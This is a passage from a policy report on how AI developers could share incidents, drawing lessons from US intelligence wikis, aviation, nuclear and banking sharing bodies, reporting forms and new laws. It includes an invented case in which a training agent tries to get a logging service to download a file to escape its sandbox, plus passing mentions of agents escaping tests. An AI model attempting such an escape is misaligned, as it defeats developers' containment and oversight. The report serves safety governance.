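| Intelink, from 1994 | Linked the agencies through a search engine, a file store, blogs and a messenger | Staff across the agencies and the military, on separate unclassified, secret and top-secret networks | Officials would find and exchange other agencies' documents |
| Intellipedia, from 2005 | Let users write and edit an encyclopedia, on the same software as Wikipedia | Anyone with an Intelink account | Analysts would pool what they knew and eventually write official assessments there |
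| A-Space, from 2008 | Offered profiles, discussions and document stores, much like Facebook | Analysts only, with a few exceptions | Analysts would find their counterparts in other agencies and test ideas on them |

A-Space could hold more sensitive material than Intellipedia because fewer people had access, and it was exempt from many originator-control rules. In July 2013 its managers opened it to staff who were not analysts. Concern about extending the exemptions to so many people had delayed the change for more than a year. Under the final compromise, users could post originator-controlled documents only in closed workspaces.

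Expectations for Intellipedia were high in its early years. Dorobek's *The Intelligence Community Writes the Book on Collaboration* (2009) described it and its companion tools as years ahead of what most companies had. Enthusiasts gave garden trowels to people who tidied its pages, and CIA managers offered free dinners for the best pages.

### The survey at the CIA

Gregory Treverton's 2016 study for the IBM Center for The Business of Government examined how much people used these tools. He focused on the CIA, the NSA and two Pentagon agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images. He collected usage figures from the people who ran the tools, held working sessions with about 50 officers, and had colleagues inside the agencies circulate a survey that took less than five minutes.

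Colleagues posted some of the surveys on the tools, where mostly enthusiasts would see them. To reach other people, those at the CIA also e-mailed a survey to specialists in analytic methods and to several classes from the agency's school for analysts. The table shows the answers of 142 CIA respondents.

| Tool | Never used it | Only read it |
|---|---|---|
| Jabber, the shared messenger | 107 | – |
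| A-Space | 93 | 23 |
| eChirp, a copy of Twitter | 82 | – |
| Intelink blogs | 41 | 78 |
| Intellipedia | 11 | 74 |

Another 18 people had contributed to A-Space once or twice and then stopped, so at most eight of the 142 still contributed. But 140 of the 142 used SameTime, the CIA's own messenger, every day.

The survey covers one agency, and it is unknown how well the 142 respondents represent it. If some of them were recruited through the tools, the true level of use was probably even lower. Intellipedia was used most, perhaps because its keenest promoters worked at the CIA, but even so, most respondents only read other people's pages on it or did not use it.

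Registration figures don't show how little a shared platform is used, because people register for many reasons. One DIA officer signed up for every new tool and entered just enough to direct visitors to his home page on Intellipedia, so he counted as a user of all of them. Treverton discusses a suggestion to require every officer to register for three shared tools. That might make officers more familiar with the tools, but it would make the number of registered users meaningless.

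Total traffic can also mislead, because a platform can be busy while one important agency is largely absent. In December 2012, people sent more than 800,000 Jabber messages a day on the top-secret network, but three quarters of the respondents from the CIA, the agency that knew about Khalid al Mihdhar's visa in 2000, had never used Jabber.

### Why people stayed away

Treverton groups the obstacles into three clusters, which he ranks from least to most important: classification, clumsy tools, and distrust and weak incentives.

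Classification mattered most at the NSA, whose officers work closely with colleagues in the other Five Eyes countries. The top-secret version of Intelink was closed to foreigners, so an NSA officer who posted there would not reach some of the people he most wanted to.

The tools were also awkward to use. Users needed several passwords, which expired, and had to remember special commands to edit a wiki page. Agencies had plenty of money in the mid-2000s and often built their own tools, so people didn't know where to post. One respondent thought A-Space had been a mistake because it drew away users Intellipedia needed.

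Managers gave intelligence staff little reason to put up with the difficulties of using shared platforms. They promoted people for being the recognised expert on a subject, and sharing knowledge could weaken an analyst's claim to be that expert. Many officers thought managers regarded time on the platforms as "goofing off". A CIA blogger called himself "practically unpromotable". Another official said he had lost a leadership post for collaborating too much, because his manager asked why he was needed if everyone else knew what he knew.

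Analysts also feared that someone in another agency would use their ideas and publish first, and that their own bosses would then ask why they had been slow. On a blog, they often could not tell who was commenting or how much that person knew.

The ranking is Treverton's judgement, and he did not check whether bloggers really got fewer promotions. Some of the complaints come from people who loved the tools and felt unappreciated. But his survey supports the view that clumsy tools were not the main problem, since CIA staff who used one messenger all day mostly ignored another that did the same job. Part of the explanation may simply be that most people work mainly with colleagues in their own agency, so they have less need for a messenger that reaches other agencies.

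Waiting for a younger generation to adopt shared platforms did not help much. New recruits used social media at home, but they soon learned that their managers did not reward using similar platforms at work.

### Discussion and joint reports

Treverton distinguishes *discourse collaboration*, in which people discuss a shared interest, from *substantive collaboration*, in which they produce a report together. If a CIA analyst and a DIA analyst discuss a new North Korean missile on a blog, but their agencies then publish separate reports, only discourse collaboration has taken place.

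Agencies had to consult each other before publishing, a step they called coordination. This meant getting another office's approval for a nearly finished report, usually by e-mail. Using the shared tools was optional, so an analyst with a deadline could skip the blog. She still needed approval from her own agency's editors, which turned her draft into an official report with the agency's name on it.

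In the second half of the 2000s, the US intelligence agencies tried putting their reports on a single site, Intelligence Today. They argued about whose report should appear at the top, and none wanted to provide analysts to run the site. The Director of National Intelligence handed the project to the CIA, and it ended within a year.

### Evidence in favour of A-Space

*How A-Space is Shaping Analysts' Work* (Dixon, 2009) provides the most favourable evidence. Dixon interviewed 20 DIA users for about an hour each, at their desks with A-Space open. They said its greatest benefit was finding people in other agencies who worked on the same subject. One DIA analyst asked a question on A-Space and got 33 replies from 16 organisations, including the Treasury and the Air Force. He could have e-mailed the question only to people whose names he already knew.

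The interviewees also trusted one another more than Treverton's respondents seemed to. All of them had heard stories of people stealing unfinished work, but most said this wouldn't stop them from posting. They could see each other's profiles and often thanked each other for helpful posts. Several assumed that anyone on A-Space was there to collaborate.

A team responsible for A-Space's requirements picked the interviewees from its heavy, medium and light users, and everyone Dixon interviewed had posted at least once. Of about 1,000 registered DIA users, more than 500 had never started a discussion, answered a question or posted a document, and some managers had ordered their staff to open accounts. The DIA both managed A-Space and commissioned the study. The interviews are good evidence of what willing users gained, but not of how many other analysts would have gained the same.

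People who never post on a shared platform may still benefit from it. Dixon notes that on two successful websites for US Army officers, 80 percent of members never posted, but some of these members passed on what they read to colleagues. A platform for AI developers could be useful in the same way if, for example, a safety researcher at Meta reads a warning and tells the team that runs the tests.

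Even keen users rarely wrote reports together on A-Space. One draft was opened 156 times but drew only six replies. An exception was an analyst who had produced 11 articles for the DIA's daily digest, three of them with people outside the agency. He thought that without A-Space he would have written only one joint article, with a DIA colleague. Dixon suggests that people readily adopt a tool that lets them do something new, but seldom change a process that already works.

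### Tools that met a daily need

Inteldocs, Intelink's file store, was less fashionable than the wiki or the blogs, and its managers felt that people undervalued it. Its use soared when the Pentagon restricted memory sticks after the WikiLeaks disclosures. Staff still had to move files, so they turned to Inteldocs without anyone having to persuade them that sharing was good. It came to hold more than a million documents on each of the secret and top-secret networks.

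A chat room called GlobalScene did well for a different reason. Its members needed one another's observations while events were still unfolding, and their agencies had no report to compete over. In 2009 satellite operators, military watch staff and analysts from several agencies used it to follow preparations for a foreign weapons test. Few of them had met. Some members moved information between their agencies within the security rules, and trained staff welcomed newcomers and encouraged them to take part.

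AI developers could get their staff to use a shared platform by making its warnings part of a task the staff already have to do. Before releasing a model, for example, a company could test it against every relevant warning on the platform and list the results in its system card. The staff who write the card would then have to open the platform, and a rival that had posted a warning could see whether it had been used.

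### The plan for jointly approved reports

Chris Rasmussen, who promoted Intellipedia from the start, concluded that agencies needed to change how they published. In a 2009 presentation, Roades and Rasmussen pointed out that agencies produced more than 50,000 analytical reports a year, many of them redundant and unread. They proposed a single wiki page for each subject that anyone could edit. Each agency's reviewers would approve a particular version of the page. A reader could see, for example, that the CIA and the NGA had approved one version, and compare it with later changes.

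In 2010, Rasmussen's *Increasing “Jointness” and Reducing Duplication in DoD Intelligence* presented joint writing by intelligence agencies as a way to save money, after the defence secretary had asked staff for ideas. The proposal addressed a real difficulty, because agencies would have kept their own reviews and their names on the result. Rasmussen's team at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency also built a prototype, Living Intelligence, in which each page would have a summary, a timeline and lit-up logos for the agencies that had approved it.

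Agencies never adopted the system widely, because each had its own process for approving classified reports. A smaller version of the idea continues in Tearline, a project that publishes unclassified work. According to *The Public's Daily Brief*, a US intelligence website, the NGA produces these reports with academic and non-profit partners. Publishing only unclassified work avoids the hardest part of the original plan, getting rival agencies to approve the same classified text.

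Rasmussen (2024), in *How Open Source Limitations Must Be Overcome*, still thinks the early tools helped change the agencies' habits, and that the agencies are far more integrated than before 2001. He helped run the tools, so this is a participant's opinion. Writing about intelligence from public sources, he considers "culture" too vague an explanation for slow progress and blames the lack of an official product. The same explanation fits Intellipedia, where an analyst could write an excellent page and still have to produce a separate report for her own agency.

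Frontier developers publish their own safety findings in system cards and threat reports. The shared jailbreak ratings at least give staff at the Frontier Model Forum's member companies a joint project to complete. They could also publish a joint review every few months of how agents escaped their tests, showing which companies approved each finding.

### What automation can and cannot solve

The US government tried to remove most of the effort of sharing by offering Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service protected by the 2015 cybersecurity act. Participants' computers exchange threat indicators in a standard format, so nobody has to write a post or edit a wiki.

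The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that both the number of participants and the volume of indicators they shared had dropped sharply since 2020. Automation makes each contribution easy, but a participant still needs a reason to connect its systems and keep them connected. A network address alone may also be of little use to recipients, who do not know who was using it or whether the attacker still is.

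AI developers could automate some exchanges in the same way, such as sharing hashed prompts from a distillation campaign. Automation would help much less with sharing information about a misbehaving agent. In July 2026, Anthropic needed to know what OpenAI's agents had done, and a person had to work out what had happened and describe it.

### Forms for reporting AI flaws

AI has several separate places to report problems. The AI Incident Database is open to the public, but much of its content comes from press coverage, so more entries don't show that developers have become more willing to report. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs a scheme through which organisations can submit AI incidents and learn about anonymised incidents from others.

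*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting forms and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Frontier Model Forum. It examines how the forms work but does not count the reports each one receives. The table shows six of the forms.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Accepts anonymous reports | Provides for sharing with other organisations |
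|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Google, AI flaws | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, security flaws | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| CERT, a software security centre | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |

Researchers who find flaws in AI systems face much the same confusion as intelligence analysts did. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms, and some people post jailbreaks on social media instead. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to fill in a different form for each company.

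Short forms are easier to complete but may leave out what the recipient needs. To fix a flaw, a developer wants to know the model's exact version, how the user accessed it and sometimes which country the user was in. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Only Google's form and CERT's include a question about whether the reporter has already made the flaw public, although this affects how fast the recipient must act.

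The last column shows only what the organisations' rules provide for. Like an account on A-Space, a rule that allows sharing makes it possible but is not evidence that anyone shares. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect a rival's model.

To reduce the duplication, Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that sends one report to whichever developers, security bodies and databases the reporter chooses. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and hides questions that don't apply. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option. The team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

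FLARE-AI partly avoids the incentive problem. If an outside researcher sends the same jailbreak to OpenAI and Google, neither company has to decide whether to help the other. But this works only for flaws that outsiders can find. When an agent tries to escape from a company's private test, only that company's staff can report it, and an easier reporting form doesn't give them a new reason to do so. The tool also keeps no central copy of reports, which protects reporters but means only the recipients can say how many reports arrive through it.

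### Measures of real use

A platform shared by AI developers could publish figures showing whether people depend on it. Suppose six companies each give 50 staff access, and together they send 100 warnings in a year, with every warning going to the other five companies. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Registered staff | 300 | That managers asked people to open accounts |
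| Staff who posted or replied in the last 90 days | 24 | How many people take an active part |
| Effective number of contributing companies | 2 of 6 | Whether the exchange is mutual |
| Warnings that led a recipient to search its records or run a test | 60 of 500 deliveries | Whether recipients take the warnings seriously |
| Searches or tests that found a problem | 9 of 60 | Whether the warnings were useful |
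| Serious incidents shared before they became public | 5 of 20 | Whether companies use the platform when it matters |

The effective number of contributors is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each company's share of the warnings. If all six companies send equal numbers, the result is 6. If one sends 70 percent and the others send 6 percent each, the result is 1 / (0.7² + 5 × 0.06²), or about 2, meaning the platform works almost as if it had two equally active members. Every warning counts equally in this calculation, so a company could raise its share by sending trivial ones.

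Companies could not improve the last measure by sending more trivial warnings. To calculate it, someone has to compare the platform's records with a separate list of serious incidents, including some found by an outside auditor. A company might post one vague line to claim it had shared an incident, so a warning should count only if a recipient confirms it contained enough information to act on.

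Low figures are not always a bad sign. A company may reasonably ignore a warning about a feature its models lack, and counting posts misses people who read without posting, as some did on A-Space. The platform could therefore also run drills. With the members' agreement, it could place harmless traces of a made-up attack in each company's test records, send a warning a few weeks later and count how many companies find the traces within two days. This would test whether staff read and act on warnings, but not whether they would report an embarrassing failure of their own.

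Publishing the figures separately for quiet months would also help, because the intelligence agencies' burst of sharing in late 1999 ended when the alarm passed.

The Frontier Model Forum could already apply the strictest measure to its members' 2026 break-ins by reporting how many were shared with other members through the private channel before the public heard about them.

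## Confidential reporting bodies and industry sharing centres

Pilots, nuclear plant operators and banks all report incidents to outside bodies, which pass on the lessons. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects reports from individuals. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects its members' plants. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's information sharing and analysis centre, circulates warnings about attackers.

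| | ASRS, since 1976 | INPO, since 1979 | FS-ISAC, since 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | Plant operators and visiting inspectors | Security staff at member firms |
| To whom | NASA, which does not regulate airlines | A non-profit that the operators set up | A non-profit that serves its members |
| What the body removes | Names of people and companies | Little among members, but ratings stay private | The firm's name, if the firm asks |
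| Protection for the reporter | Limited immunity from penalties | Confidentiality | Handling labels and the 2015 cybersecurity act |
| What comes back | Alerts, a newsletter, a public database | A rating, advice, lessons from other plants | Alerts and contact with other firms |
| Who pays | The aviation regulator | The operators | The members |

### Aviation's promise from the regulator

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. The United pilots told their company, but there was no way to pass the information to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

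The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to hear about such near misses, but it could also suspend a pilot's licence. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from AOPA, a US pilots' association, explains that the FAA asked NASA to act as a third party because it recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from reporting. The FAA pays for the reporting system and NASA runs it.

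A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude can send NASA a report. An analyst reads it and may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then removes the names of people and companies and any other identifying details (NASA, 2016). The analysts are mostly industry veterans. Together they have more than 175,000 hours of flight time in over 90 types of aircraft, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

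The FAA may not use the pilot's report to punish anyone, and it says it may not even ask NASA who was involved. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years and the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded. The FAA narrowed the protection after its head in the late 1970s objected to what he called "blanket immunity".

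By September 2017 the system had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued more than 6,350 alerts, according to NASA (2017). AOPA notes that about 42 percent of reports do not involve broken rules, so immunity was only part of the reason people reported. As NASA's *program briefing* explains, the alerts go to people who can correct the problem. Everyone else can read a newsletter, *CALLBACK*, and search the database.

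Some problems show up only when analysts put many reports together. In 1991 ASRS staff who studied reports of aircraft at the wrong altitude found that crews most often confused 10,000 and 11,000 feet, which controllers read out as "one zero thousand" and "one one thousand". A single pilot would have put the mistake down to a moment's inattention. US rules now let controllers add "ten thousand" or "eleven thousand" for clarity, though the study may not have been the only reason for that rule.

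Confidential reporting needs steady funding. InvestigateWest, a non-profit news outlet, reported some years ago that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20 percent of them, because funding had not risen since 1997. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, since a rise may mean that flying has become riskier or that pilots have become more willing to report.

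ASRS removes much of the legal fear and some of the reputational fear that deter people from reporting. Copying it for AI would be difficult for three reasons.

Six companies are too few to reliably conceal which one sent a report. Suppose a report mentions three details, such as the month, the type of task and the use of an outside contractor, and each detail fits half of all developers. Each of the five other companies then has a one-in-eight chance of matching all three, so about half the time the sender is the only company that fits. An individual engineer among thousands of colleagues would be harder to identify, unless only a small team saw the event.

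A confidential reporting body for AI would also have few events to work with. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has issued roughly one alert for every 234 reports. At the same rate, a body that received 100 AI reports a year would issue an alert about every 28 months. Its analysts would have to investigate each report individually, because they could not wait for a pattern to emerge from events that have little in common.

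The last difficulty is that developers who admit to a failure mostly fear losing customers, and no regulator can promise that those customers will stay. The FAA, by contrast, could waive penalties because it imposed them.

NASA also collects reports of near misses from railway staff under an agreement with the rail regulator, so the approach can extend beyond aviation. But rail, like aviation, has many workers doing similar jobs.

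### Nuclear power's inspections by peers

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and turned down the emergency cooling, but they found the open valve in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer saw the danger and urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. The warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

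The companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. INPO collects accounts of events from every plant, works out which ones matter elsewhere and tells operators what to change. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other operators also spends a couple of weeks at each plant watching the work. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

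The public does not see the grades, but chief executives of the other companies learn who is doing well and badly when they meet. INPO can also put pressure on a company directly. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years. Early in 1988 INPO told the company that its top management was at fault, and the chairman and president left soon afterwards.

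INPO's grades affect what plant operators pay for insurance. Operators buy much of their property cover from a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. The mutual requires INPO membership and takes INPO's assessments into account when it sets premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs more to insure, even if it has no accidents.

AI developers would all benefit from helping each other with safety, as INPO's founders did, but the founders could do so at almost no commercial cost. In 1979 most electricity companies were regional monopolies with prices set by state officials, so a company in Illinois could teach one in Pennsylvania how to run a reactor without losing customers. Each also had a great deal to lose from the other's mistakes, since another meltdown could have led the government to close plants across the country.

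A sharing body can survive competition between its members, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) did when several US states opened their electricity markets in the 1990s. But by then INPO's routines were nearly two decades old, and a strong regulator was ready to step in if they failed. A new body for AI would start without established routines or a regulator of that kind.

The small number of developers would be less of a problem for INPO's approach than for ASRS's, because INPO does not rely on hiding a plant's identity from other operators. INPO also sends inspectors to plants, so a company cannot keep its failures quiet just by not reporting them. Using peers as inspectors would not work for AI developers, however, because a Google engineer who spent two weeks watching OpenAI train agents would learn trade secrets as well as safety practices. Professional inspectors with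 no job at a rival could replace them, but they would need to keep up with a fast-moving field without working in it.

Nuclear inspectors also know fairly well what good operation looks like, since many reactors have similar designs and run for decades. Experts don't yet agree on the right way to contain an AI agent, and an agent may be obsolete before its inspectors return. A grade from 1 to 5 would suggest more certainty than those inspectors have. They could more safely check specific facts, such as whether a test environment really has no internet access.

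### Banks and the warning about a common attacker

In 1998 the Clinton administration encouraged each critical industry to set up an ISAC, and financial firms opened theirs, FS-ISAC, the following year. It now has thousands of members, which pay fees based on their size.

Suppose a bank's security staff find an e-mail that installs new malicious software. They send the sender's address and a fingerprint of the file to the industry's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), with or without the bank's name. Analysts check the warning, mark how widely members may share it and send it out, so another bank can block the address that afternoon.

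This removes a practical barrier, because a bank does not have to know whom to call at hundreds of competitors. Anonymity works reasonably well, since any of thousands of firms could have received that e-mail. The bank also has little to be ashamed of, because it is reporting a criminal's behaviour rather than its own.

Public figures on who contributes to ISACs are scarce. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cited, few companies reported to one. The federal government's automated exchange, a similar scheme, had only six non-federal organisations sending it threat indicators in 2018, although many more were receiving them. Firms can also benefit a lot from ISAC membership without contributing, for instance by reading the guidance on frontier models, deepfakes and data governance on FS-ISAC's *AI Risk* page.

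Members that never share warnings do less harm in a large information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) than in a small one. Their fees still pay for analysts, and a small share of the members can supply enough warnings. If only 5 percent of 5,000 firms sent warnings, the analysts would still hear from 250 of them. In an exchange of six AI developers, one company would supply every warning if the other five only read them.

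The ISAC model suits some of the information AI developers hold. An account that is distilling Claude may also be distilling Gemini, just as one gang sends the same phishing e-mail to many banks. The model is much less suited to reports of misbehaving agents, because these give recipients no address to block and reveal a weakness in the sender's own product.

A closer match in size is the sharing centre that eight of the largest US telecom companies started in June 2026 (BriefGlance, *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats*, 2026). The industry already had an ISAC, but that one sits inside CISA, the US cyber defence agency. TeleInfoToday (2026) reports that the companies saw a need to work together directly because of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against phone networks. The eight competitors were willing to form a small private group after one attacker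 had hit several of them. It is too early to know how much they tell each other.

### The stalled plan for an AI-ISAC

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, to be set up by the Department of Homeland Security with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the White House's cyber office. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, as Cybersecurity Dive points out. Its stated purpose is to share information about AI security threats among critical infrastructure operators, so it might not cover a near miss in a developer's own test.

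Six months later the plan was still a draft memo. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February the CISA official Nick Andersen said he knew of no timeline and that the government wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. He also wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not set up a parallel group later.

The White House then created its own parallel group in July, bringing together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about software flaws that AI systems find, as Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports. The president's order assigned the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon, the NSA and the White House's cyber office. The group doesn't address how AI agents behave, though it may well be useful to hospitals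 and power companies.

CISA was poorly placed to press its own plan. Axios reported in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that the agency had lost about a third of its staff since the beginning of 2025, although it planned to hire again. In November, Geller found in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026) that public discussions of the new task force left the agency out. Experts told him that this could hamper work with infrastructure operators.

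The law that protects ISAC members has also been unstable. Congress has extended the 2015 cybersecurity act again, but only until 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026). Homeland Security has replaced its framework for confidential meetings with infrastructure companies, and Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that the new version omits the old liability protections.

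Some of those who already run sharing channels oppose a new one. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's sharing centre, argues for using existing centres in its response *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. Both speak for organisations that a new centre might compete with. They are right that trust takes time to build, but the existing channels have gaps. The Forum's private channel reaches only six companies. IT-ISAC says its special interest group on AI meets once a month, which is enough for discussing good practice, but incidents may need faster exchange. In July 2026, Anthropic found its three incidents within three days of OpenAI's notice.

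### How fourteen experts ranked the problem

Many people in AI security think sharing deserves more effort. At a workshop for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities. They ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems. Sharing ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness, a measure that also includes how much others are already doing and how hard the task is, as judged by seven other experts.

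Fourteen people cannot represent the whole field. The contractor Irregular helped design the exercise and employs three of the paper's authors. The paper acknowledges that several of its recommendations would bring the company business. These mainly concern testing, auditing and standards, so the conflict of interest casts less doubt on the ranking of information sharing. A few months later, Irregular's faulty test environments became one of the field's best examples of why sharing matters.

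Gekker and colleagues favour a dedicated organisation, such as an AI-ISAC, that would handle near misses as well as threats. They argue that people already know about the problem but lack institutions and technical systems. This seems too hopeful, since the intelligence agencies had both and still struggled. But the paper also suggests tying membership benefits to contributions, which would address the weakness that ISACs have shown. It also warns that the sharing body would be a valuable target, because its files would describe the weaknesses of every leading developer.

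### Pooling by insurers

Insurers have a commercial reason to collect incident data, since they need to know how often things go wrong to set prices. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents from public reports and their own customers' claims. Each entry would record the type of system, the harm, the estimated loss, the cause and, where possible, evidence such as edited transcripts.

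Confidential reporting bodies and industry sharing centres offer encouraging precedents. Pooled malpractice claims helped anaesthetists find safer practices, and deaths fell sharply. An insurer with better data than its rivals can set better prices, so it would rather not share that data, even though US antitrust law already allows insurers to pool claims data. Trout and colleagues reply that AI changes too quickly for old data to stay valuable, which gives insurers less reason to hoard it. This also makes a shared database less valuable, though insurers could still use it to learn what kinds of failure to look for.

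The lead author works for a company that insures AI, and the paper is optimistic about the AI insurance market. It calls anonymising the data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". That is plausible for the thousands of businesses that use AI agents, but much less plausible for the companies that build the models. An entry that named the underlying model would identify its developer, and the paper says that three developers account for more than 80 percent of deployments.

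Claims data would also leave out most near misses, because a near miss causes no loss to claim for. Trout and colleagues accept that persuasion probably won't get developers to reveal near misses that could hurt their reputation, and they cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. They conclude that governments will have to require some disclosure.

Their proposed mutual for frontier developers would come closer to the nuclear model. Each member would bear part of the others' losses and so gain from preventing them. Suppose a rival's accident would cost the mutual $3 billion, and a member's warning lowers the chance of it by 2 percentage points. The warning saves the mutual $60 million on average, and the sender's share, as one of six equal members, is $10 million. That is a quarter of the $40 million that sharing cost the developer in the earlier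 invented example. To make up the other $30 million, the mutual would have to charge companies more for hiding failures, as the nuclear insurer charges more for badly run plants.

### How a near miss could pass through an intermediary

In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, led by the chip maker NVIDIA, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which borrows from all three models. Under the draft principles described in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), SAFE would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations promptly and publish tests and detection rules. No single company could control its findings. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in the article, expects near-miss reports to be the most valuable part.

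Members would also be harder to identify in a group that size. In the earlier example of three identifying details, about 15 of the other 119 organisations would fit the description, compared with fewer than one in a group with five other members. But if the report is clearly about training a frontier model, readers could rule out most of the 120.

The steps below show how an intermediary for AI developers might handle an invented case. A developer is training an agent to repair software. The agent finds that a logging service accepts messages from inside the test environment and can reach the internet. It writes a message designed to make the service download a file, but a firewall blocks the download.

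1. The engineer who finds the attempt reports it within ten days. The company has agreed in advance that staff may do this without asking a manager each time.
2. Two analysts read the report the next day, one with experience in machine learning and one in computer security. They check whether anyone is in danger now, such as other users of the same logging software.
3. One of them phones the engineer and learns that the training rewarded speed, and that the agent had mentioned the firewall in its reasoning before it acted.
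4. The analysts remove the company, the model, the date and the names of internal tools. The "logging service" becomes "an internal service that could reach the internet".
5. A third analyst, who does not know the sender, tries to guess which company it was.
6. The other developers, testing contractors and government testing bodies receive an alert with a pattern to search for.
7. Within two weeks, each recipient says whether it searched and whether it found anything. Suppose two developers find similar attempts.
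8. The intermediary tells the engineer what happened and publishes one account of all three cases. It then deletes the engineer's name, and keeps only a count of how many reports each company has sent.

In step 5, the analyst would guess correctly one time in six by luck, so one correct guess means little. If the analyst were right in 10 of 20 cases, the editing would clearly be failing to hide the sender. The analysts could then cut more detail, but the line about rewarding speed might be both the biggest clue to the sender and the most useful fact for a rival.

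Merging the three cases protects the senders better than editing does, because readers can no longer tell which company did what. Waiting for a second case before sending any alert would protect the first sender even more, but it could leave other companies exposed for months. Letting the sender choose would be better. A company that does not mind being recognised could have its warning sent the same day with all the useful detail, while a more cautious one could start with a vaguer alert and add the rest once others had reported similar cases.

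The intermediary would need few staff. Ten analysts at an assumed $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or about $670,000 for each of six companies. Finding an organisation to host it would be harder. The Frontier Model Forum has the contacts, but its members control it. Trout and colleagues suggest NIST, the US standards agency, which, like NASA in aviation, has expertise but no power to punish. They would also let individual employees report to NIST, so that other developers could learn of a near miss even if the employee's company wanted to keep it secret.

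## Reporting laws, government councils and a standards authority

Confidential reporting bodies and sharing centres depend on voluntary reports. Laws in California and the European Union already require AI developers to report certain incidents, and a New York law will do the same from 1 January 2027. But the reports go to officials, and none of the three laws requires them to warn other developers.

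### What the laws require

The table compares California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53, after its bill number), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The specific EU deadlines in the table come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the act.

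| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| What companies must report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Events close to California's four | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches |
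| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Similar to California's | Officials must protect trade secrets |
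| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| What other developers receive | Anonymous yearly totals, from 2027 | A yearly report from the new office | Nothing guaranteed |

Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

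California's four kinds of incident are narrow:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. An analysis for the California State Assembly summarises this as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
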